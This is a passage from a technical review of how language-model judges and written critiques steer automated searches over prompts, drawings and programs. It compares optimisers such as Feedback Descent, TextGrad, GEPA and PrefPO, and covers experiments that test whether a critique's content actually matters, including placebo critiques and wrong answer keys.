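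Averaged over seven open models, the paper's own hypothesis came first out of 16 hypotheses 33% of the time. GPT-5, which read all 16 together and listed the five most plausible, put it first 17% of the time. Random choice would put it first 6% of the time.

This doesn't show that a model's probabilities are better than the same model's verdicts, because GPT-5's probabilities weren't available and the open models gave no verdicts. Rajwal and colleagues also tried only one prompt for GPT-5. Experts wrote the correct hypotheses, so these may have ranked higher only because they were more fluent than the alternatives. Memorisation is a less likely explanation, because some of the best results came from models whose training data ended before the papers appeared.

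This kind of score favours predictable text, so it may penalise the unusual candidates that a search is meant to find. It takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but only alongside a check that high-scoring candidates are actually better.

### Judging research proposals

TASTE tests judgement where no answer key exists. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for research on AI safety, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, each with one proposal labelled as better.

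The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would agree with the labels 77% of the time, based on scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who set the label.

With 92 pairs, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of about five percentage points, so even 60% accuracy is barely distinguishable from chance. The uncertainty is probably larger than this, because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

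Part of the problem was that the models focused on how well a proposal answered a question that many proposals shared, although the instructions told them not to. This criterion drove 42% of their explanations on pairs that shared a question, compared with 5% on other pairs. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, though this was tested on only 18 pairs. A search can apply the same remedy by keeping the judge's prompt free of anything that shouldn't affect the verdict.

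Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Unlike repeated voting, longer reasoning can lead the judge to notice something new. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the discussion site LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time. The reader estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more effort.

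Models did much better in a test where they could see the results of their choices. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed experiments one after another, while a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, needing less than half as much computing time for experiments to reach the same score. The estimate is rough, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient as those attempts.

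The two results are compatible because in TASTE a model must predict expert opinion before anyone runs an experiment, whereas in TasteVal it can correct a bad guess after seeing the result. A search that has a scorer, even a slow or expensive one, is closer to TasteVal, which is a reason to spend some of the budget on real measurements.

### Why close pairs are harder

Late in a search, most of the remaining candidates are similar in quality. A judge that does well on a benchmark of pairs with clearer differences in quality may do much worse at ranking these candidates.

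Adding a bias to the Bradley–Terry formula shows how large the drop can be. Let $d$ be the difference in quality as the judge perceives it, and let $b$ be the effect of something irrelevant, such as length. The chance of a correct verdict is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d + b)}}$$

where $b$ is negative if the irrelevant feature favours the worse candidate.

| | Clear difference ($d = 2$) | Close pair ($d = 0.2$) |
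|---|---|---|
| No bias ($b = 0$) | 88% | 55% |
| Bias towards the worse candidate ($b = -0.5$) | 82% | 43% |

The same bias lowers accuracy by six points on the clear pair, but on the close pair it makes the model usually pick the wrong candidate. A majority of about 140 independent votes on the close pair would be as reliable as one vote on the clear pair if there were no bias, but with the bias, adding votes would make the wrong candidate more likely to win.

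In TASTE, researchers comparing proposals that answered different questions agreed on which was better 79% of the time when the scores were at least two points apart. Including pairs one point apart lowered agreement to 64%, which implies they agreed on about 61% of the closer pairs. So the benchmark's 92 pairs are comparatively easy, and a model that scores 60% on them may well do worse on proposals of nearly equal quality.

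Buvanesh and colleagues found that a method that pairs solutions with similar scores gave less consistent rankings than random pairing, though it produced less bias on code. Comparing similar solutions tests the differences that matter, but each verdict is less reliable.

Minor features may also count for more when the judge compares candidates directly. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash assess invented profiles of freelance software developers. When the model ranked three profiles together instead of scoring each alone, names, education, the prestige of former employers and matching skills gained weight, while experience and reputation lost it. The researchers suggest that minor details become tie-breakers between similar people. Their analysis is preliminary and used random groups of three rather than deliberately similar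 ones.

A judge that ranks close pairs poorly can still remove clear failures. In another experiment by Buvanesh and colleagues, a model repeatedly combined earlier solutions to a coding problem into new ones. At first, 6% of the solutions wrongly tried to call outside tools, and after ten rounds 40% did. When the model scored the solutions after each round and kept only the better half, these failures almost disappeared, and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%.

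An experimenter can find out how far to trust a judge late in a search by testing it on pairs of candidates from that stage and reporting its accuracy separately for large and small differences in quality. If its accuracy on close pairs is near chance, the judge can still discard the weakest candidates, and a slower scorer or a person can choose among the rest.

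## Written criticism as a direction for the next attempt

A judge that picks the better of two condolence letters can also write down the reason, for example that the losing letter never mentions the person who died. A search that records only the winner loses that reason. If the search passes the reason to the generator, the judge also acts as a critic, and the next edit can target that fault.

Researchers have built several optimisers on this idea since 2023. They differ mainly in which candidate the generator revises and how long a critique stays in its prompt.

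### How Feedback Descent turns a reason into an edit

Lee and colleagues published one of the simplest of these optimisers, Feedback Descent, in November 2025. One of its tasks is to draw a unicorn in SVG, a text format for images. A language model writes a first drawing from the task description alone, and this becomes the incumbent, $x^*$. Each round $t$ then has four steps:

1. The generator $M$ reads the incumbent and the history $R$ of all critiques so far, and writes a new candidate, $x_t = M(x^*_t, R_{t-1})$.
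2. An evaluator compares the new candidate with the incumbent. It returns a preference $p_t$, which is 1 if the new candidate is better and 0 if not, and a critique $r_t$ with the reason and suggested improvements.
3. The program adds the new candidate and its critique to the history, whichever drawing won.
4. If $p_t = 1$, the new candidate becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays.

The search ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if several rounds in a row bring no improvement.

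Suppose the new unicorn loses to the incumbent and receives the critique "make sure the legs are connected to the body". The next round starts from the same incumbent, but the generator now has that advice. After ten rounds it has ten critiques, even if the incumbent has changed only twice, so failed candidates still help the search. The drawback is that a bad critique also stays in the history.

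The evaluator depends on the task. For drawings, GPT-5-mini compares the two images in both orders, and the program accepts only a consistent verdict.

For prompts, the preference comes from accuracy on training questions. To write the critique, the program groups the questions by which of the two prompts answered them correctly. A language model proposes patterns in each group, such as a type of question that only the new prompt gets right, and labels the questions that fit each pattern. A statistical test then removes patterns that don't match the results. The threshold is lenient ($p < 0.1$, with as few as three examples), so some false patterns probably get through.

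In Feedback Descent's experiments on molecules, the feedback is computed data and is not written by a language model. It includes chemical properties, similarity to known compounds and a simulation of how well the molecule binds to a protein. These results therefore show the value of extra measurements more than the value of criticism.

### The gradient analogy

The gradient of an error points in the direction that increases it fastest, so a numerical optimiser steps the opposite way. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, copied this procedure in words. In their optimiser, ProTeGi, a language model receives a prompt and a few examples on which the prompt failed, and writes reasons why it could have failed, which serve as the "gradient". Another call to a language model edits the prompt in the "opposite semantic direction",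 which in practice means fixing the fault.

In each round, ProTeGi collects errors from 64 training examples and divides them into groups of four. It generates four possible reasons for the errors in each group, one edited prompt per reason and two paraphrases of each edit. It then tests eight randomly chosen new prompts per parent prompt and keeps the best four overall.

A critique can misdirect an edit, as one published example shows. A prompt for detecting jailbreaks (attempts to make an AI system break its rules) missed a message that asked for child-grooming techniques for a "school project". The critique was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks. The edit followed this critique and changed the task to detecting whether messages were related to child grooming, so the error originated in the critique.

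Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, extended the analogy to systems with several steps. Suppose a prompt produces an answer, and a language model evaluates the answer. TextGrad first asks for criticism of the answer, then shows a model the prompt, the answer and this criticism, and asks how to improve the prompt:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Prompt}} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}\left(\text{Prompt},\ \text{Answer},\ \frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Answer}}\right)$$

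The fractions stand for pieces of text, and $\nabla_{\text{LLM}}$ is a call to a language model. The procedure imitates backpropagation, which trains neural networks by passing error information backwards through their layers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradients a metaphor. The chain rule guarantees a correct result in calculus, but each step in TextGrad is model output that may be wrong, and an error in interpreting the answer can carry through to the prompt.

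TextGrad's basic update uses only the current version and the criticism of it. An option called momentum also shows the generator earlier versions. Lee and colleagues argue that the lack of history limits TextGrad in long searches. They ran TextGrad and Feedback Descent for 1,000 steps on designing molecules that bind to six proteins. Feedback Descent averaged 9.91 and TextGrad averaged 7.89. But Feedback Descent also showed its generator up to ten of the best earlier molecules, so showing it good candidates may have mattered more than showing it past feedback.

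### GEPA keeps a varied set of prompts

GEPA, whose critic reads the record of a run, chooses which prompt to revise from those that achieve the best result on at least one validation question. It excludes a prompt if another does at least as well on every question and better on some.

Suppose prompt A answers questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly, prompt B answers 1 and 4, and prompt C answers 1 and 2. The search stops revising C because A answers both of those questions and question 3 as well. It keeps B because only B answers question 4. A has the best result on three questions and B on two, so the next revision starts from A with probability 3/5 and from B with 2/5.

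Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two others on four tasks, using the small model Qwen3-8B and keeping the rest of the system, including the method of criticism, the same. Always revising the best prompt raised the average score by 6.1 points over the starting prompts, keeping the best four raised it by 5.1, and GEPA's rule raised it by 12.4. About half of GEPA's improvement therefore depended on which prompts the search chose to revise. In one run that always revised the best prompt, the search found one improvement and then used the rest of its budget without finding another.

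### PrefPO revises the losing prompt

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, March 2026) also compares two candidates, but it revises the loser. It draws two prompts at random from a pool and shows a judge only their outputs, not the prompts themselves. The judge returns a preference and a critique, which another model uses to rewrite the losing prompt. The new prompt joins the pool, and the old ones stay in it.

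Each rewrite uses one critique, so a bad critique affects only the rewritten prompt and later revisions of it. In Feedback Descent, the same critique would stay in the history for every later candidate.

| Optimiser | What the critic reads | What the generator revises | What the search keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProTeGi | A prompt and some of its errors | That prompt | The best four prompts |
| TextGrad | The current version and an evaluation of its output | The current version | The new version, and earlier ones with momentum |
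| GEPA | The record of a prompt's run on a small batch | That prompt | A pool, with revisions starting from prompts that are best on some question |
| Feedback Descent | The new candidate and the incumbent | The incumbent | The incumbent and every critique |
| PrefPO | The outputs of two prompts | The losing prompt | Every prompt |

PrefPO can work without an answer key because its judge can use a written description of good output. On nine reasoning tasks, with answers available, it averaged 87.5% over ten runs per task, compared with 87.0% for GEPA and 85.0% for TextGrad. Without answers to the training questions, PrefPO's average fell to 83.9%, and its score on one task fell from 82% to 68%. Singhal and colleagues think the judge could not reliably tell which outputs were better on that task.

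They also tested whether a stronger model helps more as judge or as rewriter. From a baseline with GPT-4o in both roles, replacing the rewriter with GPT-5 improved the result by 11.5%, while replacing the judge improved it by 6.1%. Turning a critique into a good edit therefore seems to have been the harder part. The task was following instructions, where mistakes may be easy to spot, so this may not hold for tasks that are harder to judge.

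Repeated criticism can also make a prompt much longer, perhaps because many complaints are about something missing. On the same task, TextGrad's prompts grew to 14.7 times their original length on average, and PrefPO's to 4.7 times.

### Why a direction could be worth more than a score

Lee and colleagues argue that preferences provide poor guidance because each one carries at most one bit of information. A correct critique can convey what to change and in which direction.

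Written criticism can reduce the number of attempts needed to find an improvement. Nie and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee with five qualities that can each go up or down, which makes ten possible changes. Suppose only one of them would improve the cup. If the drinker says only "better" or "not better" after each change, finding the right one by trying them in random order takes 5.5 attempts on average. A complaint about the temperature leaves two possible changes and an average of 1.5 attempts, while "too hot" leaves only one change to try.

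With 100 qualities, finding the right change from preferences alone would take about 100 attempts on average, but correct criticism of what to change and in which direction would still lead to it immediately. The advantage of written criticism over preferences should therefore grow with the number of things that could be wrong.

The argument depends on the critic knowing which change would help. A long critique of something that doesn't affect quality can be less useful than a one-bit preference.

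### What the convergence proof assumes

Lee and colleagues prove a version of this claim for an idealised problem. Each candidate is a point $z$ in a $d$-dimensional continuous space, and $r(z)$ is its quality. Each critique provides a direction $v_t$, and the search moves to $z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta v_t$.

The proof needs quality to vary smoothly, with $L$ limiting how quickly its gradient changes. It also needs a condition with another constant, $\mu$:

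$$\frac{1}{2}\|\nabla r(z)\|^2 \ge \mu\left(r(z^*) - r(z)\right)$$

Here $z^*$ is the best point. The slope has to be steep wherever quality is far below the best, so the search can't get stuck on a lower peak. Each critique's direction must be a positive multiple $\alpha$ of the true gradient plus a random error $e_t$:

$$v_t = \alpha \nabla r(z_t) + e_t$$

The errors must average zero, and their mean squared length can be at most $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the gradient. In other words, critiques must point in the direction of fastest improvement on average, and their random errors must be limited relative to the slope. With a suitable step size, the expected gap to the best quality is then multiplied in each round by at most

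$$1 - \frac{\mu\,\alpha^2}{L(\alpha^2 + \sigma^2)}$$

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the bound. If $L/\mu = 10$, $\alpha = 1$ and the critiques have no random error, the gap shrinks by at least 10% per round and falls to 1% of its original size within 44 rounds. With $\sigma = 3$, reaching 1% can take 459 rounds.

These figures assume that every critique contains the whole gradient, but a real critique often names only one fault. Lee and colleagues also give a bound for critiques that each reveal one randomly chosen coordinate of the gradient, and the number of critiques in that bound grows in proportion to $d$. With 100 dimensions, the example without random error would go from 44 rounds to about 4,600.

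They contrast these results with grid search and random sampling, which both become exponentially worse as dimensions increase. Hill climbing, which tries small random changes and uses only the scores, is a stronger competitor. On smooth problems, it typically needs about $d$ times as many steps as gradient descent, similar to the number needed when each critique addresses one random coordinate. To do much better than hill climbing, a critic would have to correct many faults at once or pick out the most important one.

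Text also has no obvious continuous space or step size. Unlike Feedback Descent, the search covered by the proof accepts every edit and keeps no history. Lee and colleagues present the proof as motivation for the method, not as a guarantee for text.

### When critiques are wrong or contradictory

The proof's conditions show several ways criticism can fail. For example, suppose a critic always recommends adding detail, whether or not a letter needs it. The average critique then no longer points towards better letters, and collecting more critiques doesn't correct the error.

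Critiques can also contradict each other, for example a request for more personal detail and a request for a shorter letter. In the proof, disagreement increases $\sigma$ and slows the search. If the critiques cancel out completely, $\alpha$ is zero and progress no longer follows from the proof. In Feedback Descent, conflicting critiques stay in the history and the generator has to reconcile them.

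The limit on random errors is hardest to meet late in a search. The errors must shrink as the candidate approaches the best possible quality, but a critic required to find a fault will probably name one even when the letter is nearly perfect.

Keeping the current best candidate until another beats it limits the damage from bad critiques, provided the comparison is reliable. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of ways to optimise systems of language models, warns that critiques can "drift, hallucinate, or overfit to anecdotal traces". The strongest systems it covers use written feedback to generate changes, and metrics or verifiers to select which ones to keep. Feedback Descent does this for prompts, which it selects by accuracy. For drawings, it gets both the preference and the critique from one model call, so a single misjudgement can corrupt both.

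### Feedback Descent against GEPA

Lee and colleagues compared the two optimisers on four tasks: answering questions that need several documents (HotpotQA), following instructions (IFBench), checking claims against documents (HoVer) and passing requests to another model without revealing private information (PUPA).

| Task | Feedback Descent, Qwen3-8B | GEPA, Qwen3-8B | Feedback Descent, GPT-4.1 mini | GEPA, GPT-4.1 mini |
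|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.00 | 62.33 | 68.33 | 69.00 |
| IFBench | 38.78 | 38.61 | 54.59 | 52.72 |
| HoVer | 60.00 | 52.33 | 57.67 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 90.90 | 91.85 | 85.66 | 94.47 |

Feedback Descent averaged 64.5 across all eight comparisons, and GEPA averaged 64.1. Feedback Descent clearly beat GEPA on HoVer with both models but clearly lost to it on PUPA with GPT-4.1 mini. The other five gaps were under 2.5 points.

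The comparison used the same models, the same multi-step programs and matched budgets. Lee and colleagues took GEPA's results from the original paper, and the table has no error bars. The HoVer scores are consistent with a test of 300 questions. With that many questions, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the 7.7-point gap with Qwen3-8B would be nearly two standard errors. This estimate doesn't account for luck in the search itself.

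The table also omits a version of GEPA that merges parts of different prompts. Agrawal and colleagues report that this version scores 56.67 on HoVer with GPT-4.1 mini, which reduces Feedback Descent's lead from 6 points to 1.

Both optimisers use written feedback, so the comparison can't show how much the feedback contributes. They also differ in how they choose candidates, what input the critic receives and whether they revise all the prompts in a program together.

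### Removing the text and keeping the score

An experiment in *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of written feedback. The paper describes MADE, a search for tasks without a computable score. A language model first splits the request into requirements that are easy to check, such as whether a chart has a title. A judge then marks each requirement as met or not, and writes suggestions. The share of requirements met decides which candidates become parents, and the generator uses the suggestions to revise them.

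On MatPlotBench, which tests code for drawing charts, the full system scored 59.85 out of 100. When Zhao and colleagues removed the written feedback but still gave the generator the score, the result fell to 54.30. A single attempt by GPT-4.1 mini scored 46.20, so the search seems to have helped even without written feedback.

This experiment keeps the same search and judge and removes only the written criticism, so it is more direct evidence of the criticism's effect than a comparison between optimisers. But it covers one benchmark, with four candidates per generation and three rounds, and reports no error bars. A language model also judged the final charts, so the search may have partly selected for charts that score well with that judge.

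The experiment also doesn't show which part of the feedback helped. Repeating the experiment with feedback that lists only the unmet requirements could separate the effect of identifying faults from the effect of advice on fixing them.

### Feedback that is always right

In 2023 experiments published in 2024, Nie and colleagues tested feedback close to what a perfect critic would give. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had ten steps to minimise functions of two variables, with the earlier points and their values in the prompt. In one version, the prompt also contained the derivative, which gives the exact direction of change. In another, it named only the variable to change. The experiment used four functions and ten trials. None of the functions had its minimum at (0, 0), because the models were quick to guess that point.

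Both kinds of feedback helped both models. Apart from the feedback, the only change to the prompt was a sentence telling the model to incorporate the suggestion, so the comparison is well controlled. It measures the best case, though, because a program calculated the feedback and it was always correct.

In another test, the model wrote its own feedback from the earlier points and values. This worked better than no feedback but not as well as the true derivative. The feedback contained no new measurements, so any gain must have come from having the model work out the trend in a separate step. Current models that reason before answering may do much of this without a separate critic.

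A further experiment improved prompts for writing poems with a fixed number of syllables per line. The directional feedback gave each line's syllable count and whether the line needed more or fewer syllables. The new optimiser's results improved reliably, but it also rejected any prompt that did worse, and Reflexion, the rival method, did not. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of selection.

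### Comparisons with less direct controls

Pryzant and colleagues compared ProTeGi with a method that only paraphrased prompts, and had both generate the same number of new prompts per candidate. ProTeGi did 3.9% better on average across four classification tasks. But its generator read both the critique and the examples the prompt had got wrong, while the paraphrasing method used neither, so seeing the errors might have helped even without a critique.

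Lee and colleagues report that Feedback Descent won every comparison with direct prompting in most of the drawing styles and subjects they tried. Feedback Descent had five rounds of revision while direct prompting had a single attempt, so the extra attempts may explain some of the advantage.

Agrawal and colleagues provide some further evidence by comparing GEPA, which revises a prompt using written feedback, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the model's weights using only scores. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA averaged 54.9 across six tasks and GRPO 48.9, even though GRPO used several times as many test runs. GRPO did better on contest maths, scoring 38 to GEPA's 32. Because the methods differ in both the feedback they use and what they adjust, the result can't be credited to written feedback alone.

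*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) reports that models generally learned less when researchers replaced a judge's critiques with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, found that critiques added little by themselves. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on conversation and writing tasks:

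| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rewards only | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| With critiques | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| With critiques and other failed attempts | 50.2 | 69.3 |

The last method, GOLF, also trained the models to revise their answers, so the failed attempts may not explain the whole gain. The failed attempts could still help a model interpret a critique, because several failures show which problems recur.

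### When raw records beat written summaries

Two experiments from 2026 found no benefit to text classification accuracy from adding written summaries to scores. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) searched for better harnesses, meaning the code around a language model that determines what it stores, looks up and reads. The generator, Claude Opus 4.6 working as a coding agent, could read earlier programs and their scores in one version. A second version added summaries written by a language model, and the full version gave the generator the raw records of each run. *MoMHa* (2026) reports a similar experiment.

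| What the generator could read | *Meta-Harness*, median | *Meta-Harness*, best | *MoMHa*, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 41.0% |
| Scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 34.9% |
| Full records | 50.0% | 56.7% | 57.0% |

*MoMHa*'s explanation is that a summary can hide which of several model calls caused a failure. With the full record, the generator can find that call and fix it without rewriting the rest. A summary of what happened may contain no advice about what to change, so the experiments don't show that all critiques are useless.

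Yang and colleagues suspected that their 2023 generators couldn't diagnose failures from the failed cases alone. Opus 4.6 seems to have diagnosed failures from the full records. With a generator this strong, a critic that condenses the record may remove more useful information than it adds.

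## Tests of whether the content of a critique matters

A search with a critic can produce better results even when the critiques are wrong. Suppose a critic complains about a letter of condolence and the generator then writes a better one. The critique may have identified a real fault, but the letter could also have improved because the generator had another attempt and the search kept the better of the two, or because the critique included advice that improves almost any letter, such as "be specific".

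Removing the written feedback from MADE lowered its chart scores, but this removed the general advice along with the diagnosis. To separate their effects, an experiment has to keep giving the generator a critique and change only its content.

### Placebo critiques

This kind of control works like the dummy pill in a drug trial. The generator receives text in place of a genuine critique, and the text lacks one ingredient:

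| Replacement | What is missing |
|---|---|
| "Try again" | All advice |
| Filler text of the same length | All advice, though the prompt stays as long |
| A genuine critique of another candidate | Any match with this candidate |
| A critique written from a wrong answer | A correct account of the mistake |

If critiques written for other candidates work as well as genuine ones, the diagnosis contributed nothing measurable, and the gain came from extra attempts, selection or advice that suits any candidate. *iFlip* (2026), which describes a system that edits a text until a classifier changes its label, reports such a gain. Random feedback beat no feedback in three of four settings, and in one of those three it raised the success rate from 51% to 67%.

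It is hard to vary the critiques while keeping the rest of the search the same. A different critique in round two leads to different candidates, which then receive different critiques, and by round ten the two searches have little in common. To address this in searches for programs that run on graphics processors, *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) proposes freezing the search at chosen rounds and changing only the feedback for the next step. This isolates the immediate effect of the feedback but misses any effect that builds up over many rounds.

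Du and colleagues note that the random arm in their audit of critics was a second random search with no feedback text, so a random arm isn't always a placebo.

### Wrong answers in the feedback

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested critiques written from wrong answers. They reasoned that if criticism behaved like a gradient, wrong answers would push the prompt in the wrong direction and reduce accuracy.

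Claude 3.7 Sonnet both answered the questions and improved the prompt. In each of ten rounds, it answered three training questions, compared its answers with an answer key and rewrote the prompt. One version criticised the answers, then the prompt, and then rewrote it, while another did everything in one step. For the placebo runs, Melcer and colleagues put wrong answers in the key:

| Dataset | Task | Wrong answer |
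|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level multiple-choice science questions | The next option in the list |
| Web of Lies | Working out which people are lying | A random answer |
| Multistep Arithmetic | Calculating with newly defined operations | The true answer plus a random number from −10 to 10 |

Each version ran 30 times without validation, so every new prompt replaced the old one. Each also ran five times with validation. In those runs, the model wrote three new prompts per round, and the best replaced the old prompt only if it did better on 50 separate questions.

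Wrong answers caused no significant loss in any of the 12 comparisons. The smallest p-value was about 0.20, well above the threshold of 0.0125. Leaving the answers out hurt performance on Web of Lies in the runs without validation, for both versions of the optimiser, but not on the other two datasets.

Surprisingly, a missing answer does more damage than a wrong one, possibly because a wrong answer still shows what an answer looks like. In Web of Lies, the model concluded "unknown" too often, and a random answer would often contradict that.

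In a longer experiment, they trained on the wrong answers for 100 rounds. The prompts never led the model to reproduce those answers, even though the rule for GPQA fits in one sentence (choose the option after the right one). So the optimiser wasn't getting much information from the answer key, whether the key was right or wrong.

### How large a loss the experiment could have missed

A finding of "no significant loss" is informative only if the experiment would have detected a loss. A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For a loss of 0.8 standard deviations, which counts as large, Melcer and colleagues calculate a power of 79% for the comparisons with 30 runs and 12% for those with five.

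The runs with validation therefore provide almost no evidence about whether wrong answers hurt. The comparisons with 30 runs provide much better evidence, but they would detect a loss half as large only about a quarter of the time. They make a large effect unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one. More runs would have been expensive, since the paper's experiments already used about $42,500 worth of model calls.

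Correct answers may matter more in the validation set than in the feedback. In an exploratory test, wrong answers in the validation set lowered accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic for one version of the optimiser ($p = 0.024$, just under the threshold of 0.025). The evidence is weak, but the effect is plausible because wrong validation answers can make the search keep a worse prompt.

### General habits and a useful falsehood

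Melcer and colleagues think most of the improvement comes from advice about format and general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping the answer within the length limit. A prompt in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) contains similar advice, including a long warning that an empty response scores zero and an instruction not to overthink. A critic can derive such advice from almost any failed answer without knowing the right one.

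They also asked Claude to improve the prompt without showing it any questions or answers. This alone raised accuracy on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. Feedback on the model's actual answers worked better than this on Multistep Arithmetic and, when validation wasn't used, on Web of Lies. Seeing the model's attempts therefore seems to have helped, even if seeing the correct answers didn't.

The history of one very successful Web of Lies prompt shows how a false critique can raise a score. Removing the prompt's eight sections one at a time showed that the third mattered. That section told the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely, because the puzzles always have definite answers.

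That is false, since the honesty of some people in these puzzles can't be determined. Melcer and colleagues traced the instruction to a run in which a language model acted as critic without access to the answers. The generator had answered "unknown" for all three people in a puzzle. The critic wrongly replied that all three were telling the truth, and later feedback added that such puzzles are designed to have definite answers. The instruction still raised accuracy, because it nearly banned "unknown", which is rarely the right answer. Feedback from the real answer key led to milder and more truthful instructions, but the model often ignored them.

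When a critic was used on Web of Lies, testing five new prompts per round clearly beat accepting every new prompt, but testing only one per round did not. The benefit of validation there seems to have come mainly from having more prompts to choose from.

All of these results come from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and one family of optimisers, and they varied a great deal between runs. The model dates from early 2025, and a newer one may produce better lessons from the questions it gets wrong.

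### Critiques that don't depend on the errors

*Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used fake mistakes instead of wrong answers in an experiment with older models. GPT-4 improved prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat after reading either real mistakes or fake ones, which the researchers drew from a training set where they had reversed all of Llama's answers. The final prompts did about equally well on three tasks, and slightly worse with fake mistakes on a fourth, which involved counting objects.

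The critiques on that fourth task suggest why the difference was so small. A common complaint from GPT-4 was that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one. It made up 20% of the critiques of real mistakes and 12% of those of fake ones, and sometimes appeared even when the prompt already covered the point. From the second round on, more than half of the complaints about a prompt repeated an earlier one about the same prompt. Ma and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's critiques were guesses based on prior knowledge of the task.

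Ma and colleagues took prompts that had been through one or two rounds of criticism and searched for better wordings of them. On most tasks, the best of these beat the best rewordings of the original prompts. The critiques had therefore added something useful, but the first rewrite often expressed it badly. PrefPO's results are consistent with this, since a stronger rewriter helped more than a stronger judge.

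The models are several generations old, and the comparison shows only the best of three runs for each method. The same experiment with a current model could easily turn out differently.

### Second attempts that repeat the first mistake

If a critique identifies the real fault, the next attempt should at least avoid that fault. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested this on eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. The models had to write trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The obvious answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models could not reuse questions from published tests of this kind.

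Each model wrote four questions, considered why any had failed, wrote itself advice and tried again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But a plain request to replace the failed questions worked about as well as advice in the form of keywords or step-by-step instructions. The third kind of advice, an explanation of the failure, worked better overall, although the advantage wasn't significant in six of the eight models individually.

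When a second attempt failed, 85% of the time it failed in the same way as the first. Random draws from the observed mix of failures would have matched 75% of the time. That benchmark pools all eight models, so it may be too low if each model has its own typical mistake. The gap therefore doesn't prove that reflection entrenches mistakes, but accurate diagnosis should have pushed the repeat rate below the benchmark. Language models graded the questions and agreed only moderately with human graders.

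Some reflections have no content to test. *ReFlect* (2026) reports an experiment in which over 90% of the reflections were stock statements that everything was on track. Reflection changed an answer in one of 120 runs.

Even perfect feedback can help no more than extra attempts without feedback. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, tested GPT-4 on 100 graph-colouring problems, in which linked points in a network must have different colours. It solved 16% at the first attempt. With up to 15 more attempts and a program that checked each answer, it solved nearly 40%. The result was about the same whether the program reported only that the answer was wrong, identified one error or listed them all. Fifteen independent answers without any feedback also reached 40%.

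### Can the model use correct feedback?

The graph-colouring result may reflect GPT-4's limitations more than those of feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models complete and correct reports on texts that broke simple rules, such as an exact word count. After up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17% for a small Qwen model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99%.

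These success rates include retries and good first drafts, so they don't isolate the effect of the feedback's content. Jiang and colleagues isolated it in a second experiment by keeping a text fixed and changing only its target length, along with the feedback on how many words to add or remove. Gemma 2 9B's edits followed the request fairly closely. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for requests ranging from cutting 10 words to adding 20.

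The same correct critique can steer one model precisely and have no effect on another. Before attributing a search's lack of progress to the critic, an experimenter can give the generator a few critiques known to be correct and check whether its output changes as they direct.

### Rationales in a word-guessing search

The experiments on prompts changed the feedback throughout a run. Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, instead replayed single steps of a search with different text. The search was for the hidden word in Contexto, an online game that ranks every guess by its similarity to that word. The hidden word itself has rank 1.

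A language model proposed words, stated the chance that its first valid guess would rank in the top 100, and then gave its rationale. If the search later mutated that candidate, the prompt included the rationale, which could influence the next proposal.

In 200 runs, the models produced 12,249 of these self-reports, and the game provided a rank to check nearly all of them against. All three models were far too confident in the evolutionary search:

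| Model | Stated chance of top 100 | Actual rate | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 |
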